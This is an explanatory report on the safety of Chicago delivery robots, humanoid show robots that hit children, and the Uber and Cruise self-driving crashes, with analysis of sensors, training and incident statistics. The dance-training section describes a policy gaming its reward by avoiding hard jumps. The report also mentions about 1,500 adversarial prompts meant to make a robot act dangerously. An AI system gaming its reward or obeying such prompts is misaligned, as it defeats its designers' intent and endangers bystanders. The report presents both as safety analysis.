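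Coco has relied more on people. Its robots have a lidar and cameras on all four sides, and Coco Robotics' *Ultra Low Cost Purpose Built Autonomous Vehicles* describes their navigation as a mix of detailed maps, end-to-end neural networks and human oversight. In March 2026, according to WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago’s food delivery robots* (2026), a person was still watching every Coco robot at all times. This supervision also produces recordings of remote driving, which are the kind of data imitation learning needs. Coco's website mentions a "massive and growing" video collection for building a model that navigates by itself.

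The company is now trying to remove the remote driver. In February 2026 Coco Robotics (2026) launched a robot called Coco 2 and called it a shift to "full autonomy", with software trained in simulated streets before it drives on real ones. Jones (2026), in *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets*, reports that it can reach 13 mph in bike lanes and on roads where the law allows. Coco Robotics' *Meet Coco 2* still lists human oversight, along with a "Pilot Terminal" that shows remote staff a robot's route and any obstruction. "Full autonomy" therefore seems to mean that remote staff can still intervene but don't routinely steer.

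### Two broken bus shelters

On March 22, 2026, a Serve robot named Nasir drove through the glass wall of a bus shelter in West Town. Video described by Popular Science shows the robot almost halfway past the shelter when it veers into the glass. Two days later, a Coco robot smashed a second shelter near North Avenue and Larrabee Street. Nobody was hurt in either crash, and the companies had to pay for the repairs.

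*Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), an article carried by GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, includes the causes both companies later gave. Ali Kashani, Serve's chief executive, said that three sensors had failed at once and that the glass was hard to see in the robot's own video. He said that when one sensor fails, the others normally catch the failure.

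That reasoning depends on the sensors failing independently. If each of three sensors independently misses an obstacle once in 100 encounters, all three miss it together once in a million. Glass can make them fail together. A clean pane reflects only about 8% of the light that hits it squarely and lets most of the rest through, so a camera records the street behind it and a lidar measures the distance to whatever is there. The small reflection bounces away as if from a mirror and usually misses the sensor. Kashani did not name the three sensors, but of those on Streeter's list, only cameras and lidar observe the surroundings, and both use light. They probably all worked as designed and missed the pane for the same reason. Serve's safety filter would then have had no obstacle to keep the robot away from.

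Carl Hansen, Coco's head of government relations, said that dull light had made the glass hard to detect and that a remote operator had decided to drive through the shelter to get around one of its posts. He ruled out a sensor malfunction. The operator presumably relied on the robot's own cameras, and so would have had much the same difficulty detecting the glass as the software did.

Other explanations for the crashes are conjecture. Vijay Kumar, Penn's dean of engineering, was "willing to bet" that changing light and reflections were to blame, and said that winter dirt makes glass easier to detect until rain washes it off. Some people on social media blamed a positioning system that Coco had begun to adopt less than two weeks earlier, trained partly on images from players of the game *Pokémon Go*. Coco told *Popular Science* that the cause had nothing to do with geolocation. The theory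 also could not explain Serve's crash.

Ultrasound can detect glass because glass reflects sound well. Malakhi Hopkins, a doctoral student in Kumar's laboratory, is developing an ultrasonic sensor to do this. As a quicker fix, Serve reprogrammed its robots to slow down around bus shelters. This is sensible because shelters do not move, so a map can mark the ones the sensors miss, but it does not help with a glass door left open across the sidewalk. Coco gave its operators more training and told them never to drive through a shelter, however clear the way looks.

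### A traffic jam of robots

On August 31, 2026, a woman out running filmed a group of Coco robots blocking a sidewalk in Lincoln Park, and the video spread in early September. Coco said a "deployment error" had made several robots reroute simultaneously as they left their station for the day (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026).

Coco's robots are a fleet, although headlines such as CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* called them a "swarm". The jam was a small common-cause failure, and Coco did not say whether a person or a program made the error. One possible mechanism is that robots with the same software all choose the same detour around a blockage and get in each other's way.

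### Counting incidents

After the March crashes, both companies cited their safety records. Hansen said in The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters* that this was the first time a Coco robot had "collided with a structure like this" in more than one million miles of deliveries. Serve claimed "hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 without a single serious incident" in CBS News' *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter*.

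Coco's claim covers every city where it operates but only one narrow kind of event, leaving out falls, collisions with people and blocked ramps. One crash in a million miles is also weak evidence of how often such crashes happen. The underlying rate could plausibly be anything from one in 180,000 miles to one in 40 million.

Chicago's own figures are much smaller. The Spokesman-Review article puts the two companies' combined distance in 2025 at nearly 30,000 miles, with a handful of safety incidents reported to the city. AllMind AI's *Convenient ordering option or ‘sidewalk hog’*, a machine-written summary of a news story, puts the number of incidents at five. If that is right, there was about one reported incident per 6,000 miles, or about 170 per million miles. People caused some of the reported incidents. City records mention a Coco robot recovered from a canal and three Serve robots that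 somebody had flipped over.

A residents' petition to pause the pilot includes a form for reporting incidents, which had collected more than 350 reports by December 8, 2025, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). That is about 70 times the number the companies reported for the year. Nobody has checked the residents' reports, and some describe worries rather than events. The two totals also measure different things, because the permit requires companies to report injuries, which don't include cases where a robot forces a wheelchair user to turn back. Robots have probably gotten in people's way far more often than either total suggests, since few people fill in a form about it.

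Serve's statement could be true if a "serious" injury means one that requires a night in hospital, but it was false when the company issued it if the word includes any injury that needs a doctor. In the autumn of 2025, a Lincoln Park man tripped over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus and needed stitches and a tetanus shot. Serve said that he had walked away without visible marks, but later processed a claim for him. CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program* describes what may be the same accident, in which a man came round a corner, stumbled over a robot and cut his eyelid on its flag.

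OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* (2026) lists a worse injury, a cyclist's head injury and broken collarbone, among the harms from Serve and Coco robots there. The entry is an AI-written summary and does not attribute the injury to either company, so it needs confirmation. AI Incident Database's *Serve Robotics* records a low-speed collision between a Serve robot and a Waymo driverless taxi on December 27, 2024, five days before the start of the period covered by Serve's claim.

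A useful safety claim would include the number of contacts with people, falls and blocked paths per mile in each city, with a fixed threshold for what counts. It would also need to compare the robots with couriers who deliver the same meals by car, by bicycle and on foot. Neither company's statement includes such a comparison. The companies send the city monthly reports, which would be a natural place to start.

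### How hard a robot can hit

Coco publishes a weight of 100 pounds, or 45 kg, and a top sidewalk speed of 5 mph, or 2.2 m/s. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed:

E = ½mv² = ½ × 45.4 × 2.235² ≈ 113 joules.

The table compares this with other things that move through a city. It assumes that Coco 2 weighs the same as the earlier robot, and it leaves out the weight of the food, which might add a fifth.

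| | Mass | Speed | Kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult walking | 75 kg | 1.4 m/s (3 mph) | 74 J |
| Coco robot on a sidewalk | 45 kg | 2.2 m/s (5 mph) | 113 J |
| Coco robot in a bike lane | 45 kg | 5.8 m/s (13 mph) | 770 J |
| Car on a city street | 1,500 kg | 11.2 m/s (25 mph) | 94,000 J |

As the companies say, a sidewalk robot is far less dangerous in a collision than a car, which carries about 800 times the energy. It can also stop within half a metre from 5 mph, based on the braking rate Streeter gives, about half the acceleration of gravity. At 13 mph, the same braking takes 3.4 m and the robot has nearly seven times the energy it has at 5 mph, so a good safety record on sidewalks would be weak evidence that Coco 2 is safe in a bike lane.

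The robot's kinetic energy is a poor guide to the injury seen in Chicago, however. When a 75 kg adult trips over a robot, even a stationary one, the body's centre of mass drops by perhaps 0.8 m and releases about 590 J, five times the robot's kinetic energy at full sidewalk speed. Streeter bases Serve's safety work on three ways energy can reach a person: collision, heat and electric shock. The collision measures limit the robot's weight, speed and braking distance. Slowing the robot down does not help when a pedestrian falls over a parked one, because the pedestrian supplies the energy.

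### Who has to make room

The most common complaint on the petition is that robots stop in the middle of a sidewalk or crosswalk. Stopping avoids collisions but blocks the path. An able-bodied adult can step around the robot in a second or two, but someone in a wheelchair may need the kerb ramp it is standing on. Josh Robertson, who started the petition, says that people who use wheelchairs, walkers and crutches have all reported problems. Streeter says Serve follows federal disability guidance, including on the robot's height, to help people with poor sight. This makes the robot easier to detect but doesn't give people more room to pass.

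Sidewalk crowding is concentrated around restaurants. A worker in Lincoln Park told ABC7 Chicago that several robots sometimes wait outside for orders and take up much of the sidewalk (*Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes*). A resident there told the Chicago Sun-Times (2026) that she found the robots "kind of cute" until their numbers grew and she had to get a stroller, a dog and a child on a bicycle past them.

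Robertson's deeper objection is about consent. His family "instinctively got out of its way" when a robot first came towards them, and he thinks pedestrians shouldn't have to yield to a vehicle in their own space. Unlike the customer who ordered the meal, the people a robot passes haven't agreed to it. An elected council did approve the pilot, and nobody consents individually to delivery vans either. But vans mostly stay on the road, and pedestrians have nowhere else to walk. The objection seems fair for a fleet that makes thousands of trips, though too small to matter for one encounter.

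The robots' cameras also raise privacy concerns. CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve* reports that two class actions in October 2026 accused the companies of collecting data on people's faces and hands in breach of an Illinois privacy law. Coco denies collecting biometric data in Chicago, and Serve says its systems are not designed to identify anyone.

Supporters argue that the robots replace car trips. Kashani says that every robot trip is "one less trip a car has to make", and Serve's Chicago fleet manager asks opponents whether they would rather have the burrito arrive in a car or a truck. Given the energy figures in the table, this argument is strong if a courier would otherwise have driven, but weaker if the courier would have cycled or the customer would have walked to the restaurant. The pilot is supposed to show how often the robots replace each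 kind of trip.

Some residents like the robots. In CBS News' *Chicago delivery robot pilot program expansion opposed*, one said the robots stop for people, move out of the way and cross with the light, though she regretted that they take somebody's job.

### A survey, a petition and a deadline

Early in 2026, both companies asked to expand to all of the 1st Ward, on the city's near northwest side. Its alderman, Daniel La Spata, invited comments from anyone with "strong feelings" about the robots and received more than 750 responses. Nearly 84% strongly disagreed with sharing the sidewalks with them, and La Spata refused the expansion. Because he asked for people with strong feelings, the percentage is weak evidence of opinion across the ward, which has roughly 55,000 residents. Still, more than 600 people objected strongly enough to answer, and an alderman can reasonably act on that. The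 refusal applied only to the 1st Ward, although the Los Angeles Times wrote that Chicago had banned expansion.

The petition has a similar limitation, because only people who want a pause sign it. It had about 800 signatures in November 2025. By May 2026 it had more than 4,300 signatures and over 1,000 incident entries (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and by October it had 4,600 signatures. The growth could reflect more robots, worse behaviour or the publicity from two broken bus shelters. Signers are asking the city to pause the pilot until it has published safety and accessibility findings, held a public hearing and set clear rules.

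Other cities have gone further. Toronto banned delivery robots from sidewalks and bike lanes in 2021, and San Francisco restricts them. Glendale, next to Los Angeles, imposed a moratorium in 2026 after council members raised concerns about blocked ramps, unclear insurance and whether anyone had told the city before the robots arrived. Some members called the ban a "knee-jerk reaction". By Kashani's count, though, more than 20 states have broadly permitted sidewalk robots, while local governments add their own limits on speed, weight and which streets the robots can use.

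Chicago's pilot was still growing in early December 2026, when Serve expanded to Greater Grand Crossing, Chatham and West Chesterfield on the South Side, an area of more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side*. The robots there will have to leave by the end of May unless the City Council votes to let them stay.

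## Humanoid robots at public events

Unlike a wheeled delivery robot, which stays upright even without power, a humanoid robot has to keep adjusting its joints to stand. At public shows it also dances or performs martial arts, often within reach of the audience. Most of these shows are probably in China, which had more than 85% of the roughly 15,000 humanoid installations worldwide in 2025, according to analysts' estimates cited in Sol's *Robô humanoide atinge menina no rosto na China* (2026).

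News reports of accidents most often name the G1, which the Chinese company Unitree sells from about $13,500. It stands about 1.3 m tall, weighs about 35 kg and has 23 to 29 motorised joints, depending on the version.

### Training a dance

A humanoid robot's dance usually starts as a recording of a person's movements, which software adapts to the robot's proportions. The recording contains poses, such as the angle of each knee at each moment, but not the motor commands that would produce those poses in a 35 kg machine that can fall over. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning to find the commands.

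The policy practises on a simulated copy of the robot. At each step it receives the robot's joint angles and speeds, the rotation of its body and the poses that come next in the recording. It outputs a target angle q* for every joint, and a simple rule converts each target into a torque, or turning force:

torque = k_p·(q* − q) − k_d·(dq/dt).

Here q is the joint's actual angle. The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the second damps the movement so that the joint doesn't overshoot.

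The reward measures how closely the simulated robot matches the recording. *UniAct* (2025), which describes a research system for the G1, gives the match in the position of the body a weight of 50, the match in its rotation another 50, and the matches in speed and rate of rotation 20 each. The term for speed is

20·exp(−10·|v − v_ref|),

where v is the robot's velocity and v_ref the recorded one. A perfect match earns 20 points, and an error of 0.1 m/s cuts that to about 7. A separate penalty discourages abrupt changes in the leg commands.

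A robot trained to copy a recorded dance hardly needs a separate reward for staying upright, because a fallen robot matches very little of the dance. Simulators also usually end a run when the robot strays too far from the recording, so a robot that falls earns no further reward. This can lead a policy to avoid difficult moves. *Towards Adaptable Humanoid Control via Adaptive Motion Tracking* (2025) reports that strict cut-offs made jumps harder to learn, so the team relaxed them after 6,000 rounds of training. When every key pose carried the same reward, the policy learned not to jump and collected rewards from the easier poses.

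Domain randomisation works as it does for wheeled robots. *UniAct* varies ground friction between 0.5 and 1.5, shifts the centre of mass by up to 2 cm and offsets the joint angles by up to 0.05 radians, about 3 degrees. *Towards Adaptable Humanoid Control* varies the mass of the trunk from 2 kg below normal to 5 kg above. Varying the motors' delay matters more for a humanoid than for a wheeled robot, because a humanoid that corrects a wobble too late can fall.

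Teams disagree about how much variation to include when training a robot to dance. *BeyondMimic* (2025), a method that several later G1 papers build on, keeps variation to a minimum. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) mostly follows the same setup but found that more variation made the real robot steadier. Its policy completed a dance of more than two minutes on a physical G1.

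Humanoid motion policies can be trained and run with little equipment. *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* (2026) trained a policy for the G1 robot on about three and a half hours of recorded motion, with 5,680 simulated robots running at once on a single graphics card. The finished policies are also small. In *BeyondMimic*, the robot's own processor computed each step in under a millisecond. The motions the real robot completed included a side kick.

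The results can be very robust. *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026) describes a policy that was trained in simulation and ran unchanged on a real G1. Researchers pushed and dragged the robot while it moved, and it kept or regained its balance. It could also squat on a soft mattress without falling, although its training had not included such a surface. According to the paper, walking reliably on one would need dedicated training.

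### No bystanders in the simulation

This training does not involve other people. The policy in *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* receives a short history of the robot's body state and a window of motion commands from ten steps before the present to ten steps after it, so a child standing half a metre away does not affect its inputs until the robot touches the child.

The G1 carries a lidar. *BeyondMimic* used it for some motions and *Towards Adaptable Humanoid Control* used it throughout, in both cases to estimate the robot's own position. The lidar could also help detect a bystander, but a separate program would have to search its data for people and be able to interrupt the dance.

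The reward doesn't include bystanders either. A kick through empty space scores the same whether or not a child would be standing there in reality. When the foot hits somebody, the policy treats the impact as a disturbance to the robot's balance, which the pushing and dragging tests check that it can withstand. The torque rule makes this slightly worse, because a blocked leg falls behind its target angle, so q* − q grows and the motor pushes harder. Some of the G1's joints can produce more than 100 newton-metres. At a foot 0.6 m from the joint, that is a force of about 170 newtons, roughly the weight of a 17 kg suitcase, in addition to the initial blow.

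A robot that reproduces a dance's joint movements accurately can also end up in the wrong place. *UniAct* leaves the robot's overall heading out of the policy's reference motion to focus tracking on the joints' positions relative to each other. If the robot comes out of a spin 10 degrees off and then walks 3 m, it ends up about half a metre to one side, even if every joint followed the recording almost perfectly.

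These are research policies, and the software on robots at a shopping centre may differ. It may include a people detector, though nothing in the reported accidents suggests that one was working. A motion-tracking policy like these would be enough to produce the shows. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) says Unitree's robots danced at the February 2026 Spring Festival Gala without anyone steering them remotely.

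### A slap in Shaanxi and a kick in Xinjiang

On March 21, 2026, a humanoid robot spinning and kicking inside a cordoned-off area in Shaanxi province hit a boy in the face with its outstretched arm. NDTV's *Dancing Robot Slaps Child In Face At Public Show In China* (2026) tentatively identifies the robot as a G1. Handlers pulled it away, but it continued its programmed routine. *又出包！中國機器人表演到一半 突甩男童一巴掌還繼續跳* (2026), from the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報), adds that the robot kept moving for more than ten seconds while staff tried to hold it, until they shut it off. A social media post that the newspaper reproduces says a handler paused it by remote control. The boy cried, and neither report mentions a lasting injury.

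The robot at the Shaanxi show hit a child even though the show apparently had a script, a remote control and a cordon. The boy must have been inside the cordon or within the robot's reach across it, since a tape barrier holds back the audience but does not stop a robot.

On June 1, 2026, a robot in a blue clown wig kicked a boy during a martial arts performance at an amusement park in the Urumqi Botanical Garden, Xinjiang, where families were celebrating Children's Day. The robot spun in a full circle, extended a leg and hit him in the abdomen. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* records that there were no clear barriers, that the robot was probably a G1 and that nobody has established the cause. The boy fell in pain, but his mother said he was not seriously hurt. She also said that staff were slow to react, according to a Shanghai Daily post quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation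 (2026).

Accounts differ on what the robot did next. The Greek report *Ανθρωποειδές ρομπότ κλώτσησε παιδί σε επίδειξη στην Κίνα* (enikos.gr, 2026) says it staggered back a few steps and then continued its programme. The Italian report *Il robot G1 di Unitree colpisce un bimbo con un calcio rotante* (Libero Quotidiano, 2026) says it froze. The Greek account matches the expected behaviour of a policy trained to recover from pushes. The subheading of *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) says engineers believed the robot was working "as intended", but the article quotes no engineer. The remark may well be true of the policy, which could have tracked the kick perfectly. An operator may also have triggered the kick at the wrong moment.

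### What an operator can control

In an earlier accident, on November 12, 2025, a remote-controlled Unitree robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face while a kindergarten class stood around it at the science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province. She lost four milk teeth and needed three stitches. The museum says that the operator misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot incorrectly.

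A robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face at a science museum, and she lost four teeth. The fullest account is *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), from the Yangtse Evening Post's news service, 紫牛新闻. The girl's mother, who watched the museum's video, says the robot took two steps forward, then raised a leg and spun while her daughter stood still. The family says there was no fence, warning line or attendant. The museum describes the session as a training rehearsal, not a scheduled show. The family repeatedly asked for the operator's qualifications, the training records and the robot's logs, but had received none of them by late August 2026. The two sides settled that month, according to 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应：已与家属达成和解* (2026), and the museum still runs robot shows.

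Without the logs, it is unclear how the operator and the software divided the work. Most likely the operator steered the robot and chose the kick, and a learned policy carried it out, since nobody can balance a robot on one leg by controlling 29 joints with a hand-held remote. In that arrangement, the operator decides when and where a kick starts but can do little once it has begun. If the robot turns once a second with its foot 0.6 m from its axis, the foot moves at 3.8 m/s. If the operator takes half a second to notice a child and press a button, the robot makes another half turn in that time.

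Calling these accidents "operator error" is therefore accurate but not very helpful. A competent operator can keep the robot away from people before an accident happens, but this depends on training and space. China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊) interviewed an amusement park manager, identified by the pseudonym Huang Nan, for *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026). He said a complete novice can easily learn to work the remote. His park assigns an operator and a safety attendant to every show and moves people back before any large movement. Other venues decide for themselves, because the industry has no common standard for barriers, viewing distance or operator training.

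As a rough minimum, spectators would need to stand about 2 m back from the edge of a G1's intended area. Two short steps might carry the robot half a metre past that edge, and if it then falls flat, its head lands another 1.3 m away. Spectators would need to stand further back if parts can break off. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) reports that Unitree's larger H2-X lost part of a leg after a failed side flip at a demonstration in Hangzhou in October 2026.

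China Newsweek lists another collision, in Chengdu in February 2026, in which a taller humanoid left its preset path, moved towards the crowd and knocked over an elderly spectator, bruising them. In an often-repeated case from Macau in March, a woman went to hospital after a robot startled her and she felt unwell. She later went home. Police told the news agency Lusa, as Sol reports, that the robot never touched her and that an employee of a tutoring centre was operating it.

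We can't judge how dangerous these shows are from a handful of accidents, because nobody has published the number of performances. That number is probably rising fast. China Newsweek cites an estimate that China's robot rental market would grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 billion in 2026.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

The emergency stop on most machines is a large red button that cuts the power. Cutting the power makes a standing humanoid robot fall over, but it works well on a sidewalk robot, which rests on all its wheels and has brakes that can hold them.

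The fall is quick. Treat the robot as a stiff pole with its weight 0.7 m above the ground. A small lean θ₀ then grows as

θ(t) = θ₀·cosh(t·√(g/0.7)),

where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s², and t is the time in seconds. A lean of 5 degrees becomes 17 degrees in half a second, and after roughly a second the robot is on the floor. (With limp knees it would fold up instead, about as fast.) As its centre of mass drops by 0.6 m, a 35 kg robot releases about 200 joules, nearly twice the kinetic energy of a Coco delivery robot at full sidewalk speed. Not all of that would go into a person underneath, but a small child would be badly placed.

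Machinery rules generally also allow an emergency stop that brings the machine to rest under control before cutting the power. For a humanoid, this means putting both feet down, crouching or sitting, and then switching off. This avoids the fall, but it takes a second or two and requires working motors, sensors and balance software, any of which may have failed and led someone to press the button. A robot in the middle of a kick can't hold still either, because it has to put its raised foot down somewhere.

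A sensible design probably needs both a crouch, run by a separately tested controller, and a power cut if the crouch fails. Which should come first depends on where people are. Cutting the power may be better if a child is trapped under a moving arm, even though the robot falls, but crouching is better if the robot is upright with people all around it.

Grabbing a robot is an unreliable way to stop it. The handlers in Shaanxi took hold of the robot, and it kept dancing. If its policy was like the one in *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, it would have corrected for their grip as it would for any other disturbance. The training that lets a robot finish a show after a bump also makes it harder to restrain.

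Developers also have to train a policy to stop the robot. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, one robot ran 100 m faster than the human world record, but some robots had trouble slowing down after the finish. Dipam Patel, a doctoral student at Purdue University, explains in Centrum.cz's *Překonal lidský rekord a vzápětí se rozbil* (2026) that the goal was to reach the finish line, so it did not matter whether the robot then stopped or fell to pieces.

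A humanoid robot can hurt people when it falls or tries to get up. Early in 2026 a G1 lost its balance in front of an audience and hit a man in the face, drawing blood. ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Ρομπότ χτύπησε παιδί κατά τη διάρκεια επίδειξης* (2026) says its limbs struck him as it fell. A social media post embedded in the article says it kicked him while trying to get up, because its policy had learned to do whatever it takes to stand. This is only one person's diagnosis, but it is plausible, since a reward for standing up quickly favours violent leg movements if nothing penalises hitting people nearby.

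### The draft standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance. According to BSI, the British standards body, existing standards don't suffice because the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the one for driverless trucks excludes machines that balance actively.

The public summary of ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* states the basic problem, that such a robot "could become unstable in the absence of power". By mid-2026 the text was a committee draft, which national experts review before a wider vote. Novanta, a component supplier that takes part in the work, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that the project began in July 2025 and is due to take three years, so publication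 is unlikely before mid-2028. Novanta says the group wants to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose the technique. That seems right for emergency stops, since a two-legged robot and a balancing robot on wheels may need different manoeuvres.

The finished standard, ISO 25785-1, would not have covered the shows in Shaanxi and Xinjiang because it applies to industrial workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator, which may describe many show robots between dances. For other settings, ISO points to standards such as ISO 13482, on service robots. A revised draft of ISO 13482, *Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), finished its enquiry stage in November 2024 but was not published soon after. A museum could still borrow good practice from ISO 25785-1, but the standard would not oblige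 it to.

### Adding a language model

A dancing policy follows a recording and cannot respond to an instruction such as "put these parts in the tray". Developers are adding a layer above it that interprets instructions and camera images and chooses what the robot does. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, announced in November 2026, combines a reasoning model, which makes a plan from the instruction and video, with a second part that turns the plan into movement commands.

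UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that DeepMind tested the system on more than 200 tasks, such as serving food with tongs, and that success rates rose by 30–100% over the previous version. At Mercedes-Benz factories, Apollo 2 humanoids picked car parts out of containers and arranged them for assembly with a 96% success rate, or one failure in 25. This is impressive for a general-purpose system, but the result only covers handling parts in a factory.

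DeepMind's reasoning model, released in July 2026, can halt a humanoid when a person comes close and let it resume when the area is clear, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. A motion-tracking policy lacks this function. For version 2.5, kv.by's *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5* reports that real-time control raised the share of tasks done safely near people by 43%. If this is a relative increase, the earlier share was at most about 70%, since 70% × 1.43 is already 100%. If it means percentage points, the earlier share was at most 57%. Either way, the earlier share was poor, and the new one could still be well below 100%.

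DeepMind published about 1,500 prompts designed to make a robot take a dangerous action. The new system resisted 98.8% of them according to UA.News, or 99.5% according to kv.by. Nobody tricked the robot in the reported accidents, and a system that refused every malicious request could still swing an arm into someone it had not noticed.

General-purpose language models can now direct humanoids too. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, describes a test of nine models that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published on November 25, 2026. Each model wrote and ran code to direct a simulated G1 through ten household and industrial tasks, while a separate controller kept the robot balanced. The models had five practice runs per task and were then tested with new room layouts and lighting.

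The best of the nine models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. It did very well at crossing a warehouse, playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor. If it succeeded in every episode of those four tasks, it succeeded in 21 of 60 on the other six. The main difficulty was using the hands. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher attempts the models together placed five dishes in the rack.

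The robot relied heavily on its balance controller. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found in July 2026 that language models mostly fail when driving a robot's joints directly, and that they could not control a humanoid without a pretrained policy underneath. Newer models are better at controlling robot arms directly, but speed remains a problem. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* says that an earlier version of Astra was far too large to run on board and paused for seconds between movements. In three seconds, a child running at 2 m/s covers 6 m. Gemini Robotics 2.5 also runs on remote servers, so its commands arrive with some delay. A language model can assess whether a room is too crowded for a kick, but stopping a kick that has started requires a faster onboard system.

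None of the ten tasks measured how the robot behaves around people. The closest evidence is a separate experiment in which Artificial Analysis told nine models that a dish was fragile. Seven of them, including Astra, broke it at least once. Even a perfect score on a similar test with people would be weak evidence of safety. If a simulated robot performed 100 times beside a child without touching them, the true rate of contact could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, a robot giving ten shows a day would touch someone about twice a week.

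## Two self-driving car crashes: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

A test driver in an automated car is there to correct the software's mistakes. This arrangement failed in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018, when a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road. In San Francisco on October 2, 2023, a car with nobody inside, run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path. It then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) while trying to pull over.

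Both crashes are unusually well documented. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the Tempe crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Cruise (2024) released two reports it had commissioned on the San Francisco crash. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash itself, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise told regulators afterwards.

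### Tempe: six labels and no brakes

The Uber car was a Volvo XC90 with added sensors and Uber's driving software. At 9:58 p.m. it was driving itself north in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph, on a dry, lit road. Herzberg was crossing from the left, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Forecast | Car | Operator |
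|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path | Continues at 44 mph | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | Continues | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | Continues | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane | Continues | Looking down, though Herzberg is now in plain view |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two forecasts above | Continues | Looking down |
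| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | Continues | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane | Continues | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Holds back braking for one second | Looks up shortly afterwards |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking ahead |
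| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Travelling at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

The sensors worked, but the software mishandled their readings, as NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains. The software labeled each object, assigned it a likely goal based on the label, and combined that goal with the object's past positions to forecast its path. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along the lane. An unknown object had no assigned goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded the object's past positions and started again.

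This reset contributed more to the crash than the wrong labels did. Judging by the lane layout, Herzberg walked roughly 9 m in those 5.6 seconds, at a brisk and steady 1.6 m/s. Even a straight-line forecast would have put her in the car's lane as the car arrived, whatever label the software gave her. But each time the software changed her label, it treated her as a new object with no known speed.

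The software also had no goal to assign to a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. It could forecast such a person's path from their speed only while it kept labelling them a pedestrian, and it never labelled Herzberg as one. Uber knew that people crossed outside crosswalks, both there and elsewhere. Its operator training covered jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

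### What the brakes could still have done

When the software finally placed Herzberg in the car's lane, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s and had about 22 m left. To stop in that distance it needed a deceleration of

a = v²/2d = 19.3²/(2 × 22.3) ≈ 8.4 m/s².

Tempe police found that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. Uber had capped the software's braking at 7 m/s², so the software classified the collision as unavoidable. In such cases, it was designed not to brake hard just to reduce the severity of the impact. The software also delayed any braking for one second. Uber called this feature "action suppression" and had added it because false alarms might make the car brake violently. The car slowed from 44 to 39 mph mostly because it was already slowing for a right turn.

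Removing only the one-second suppression of braking would have changed little, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. Under that limit, braking from the moment of recognition would have cut the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 mph. Under the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted afterwards, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph, with roughly a third of the actual impact's energy. These estimates, which ignore the short delay before brakes respond, suggest that the car mainly needed either an earlier forecast or a limit that allowed much harder braking.

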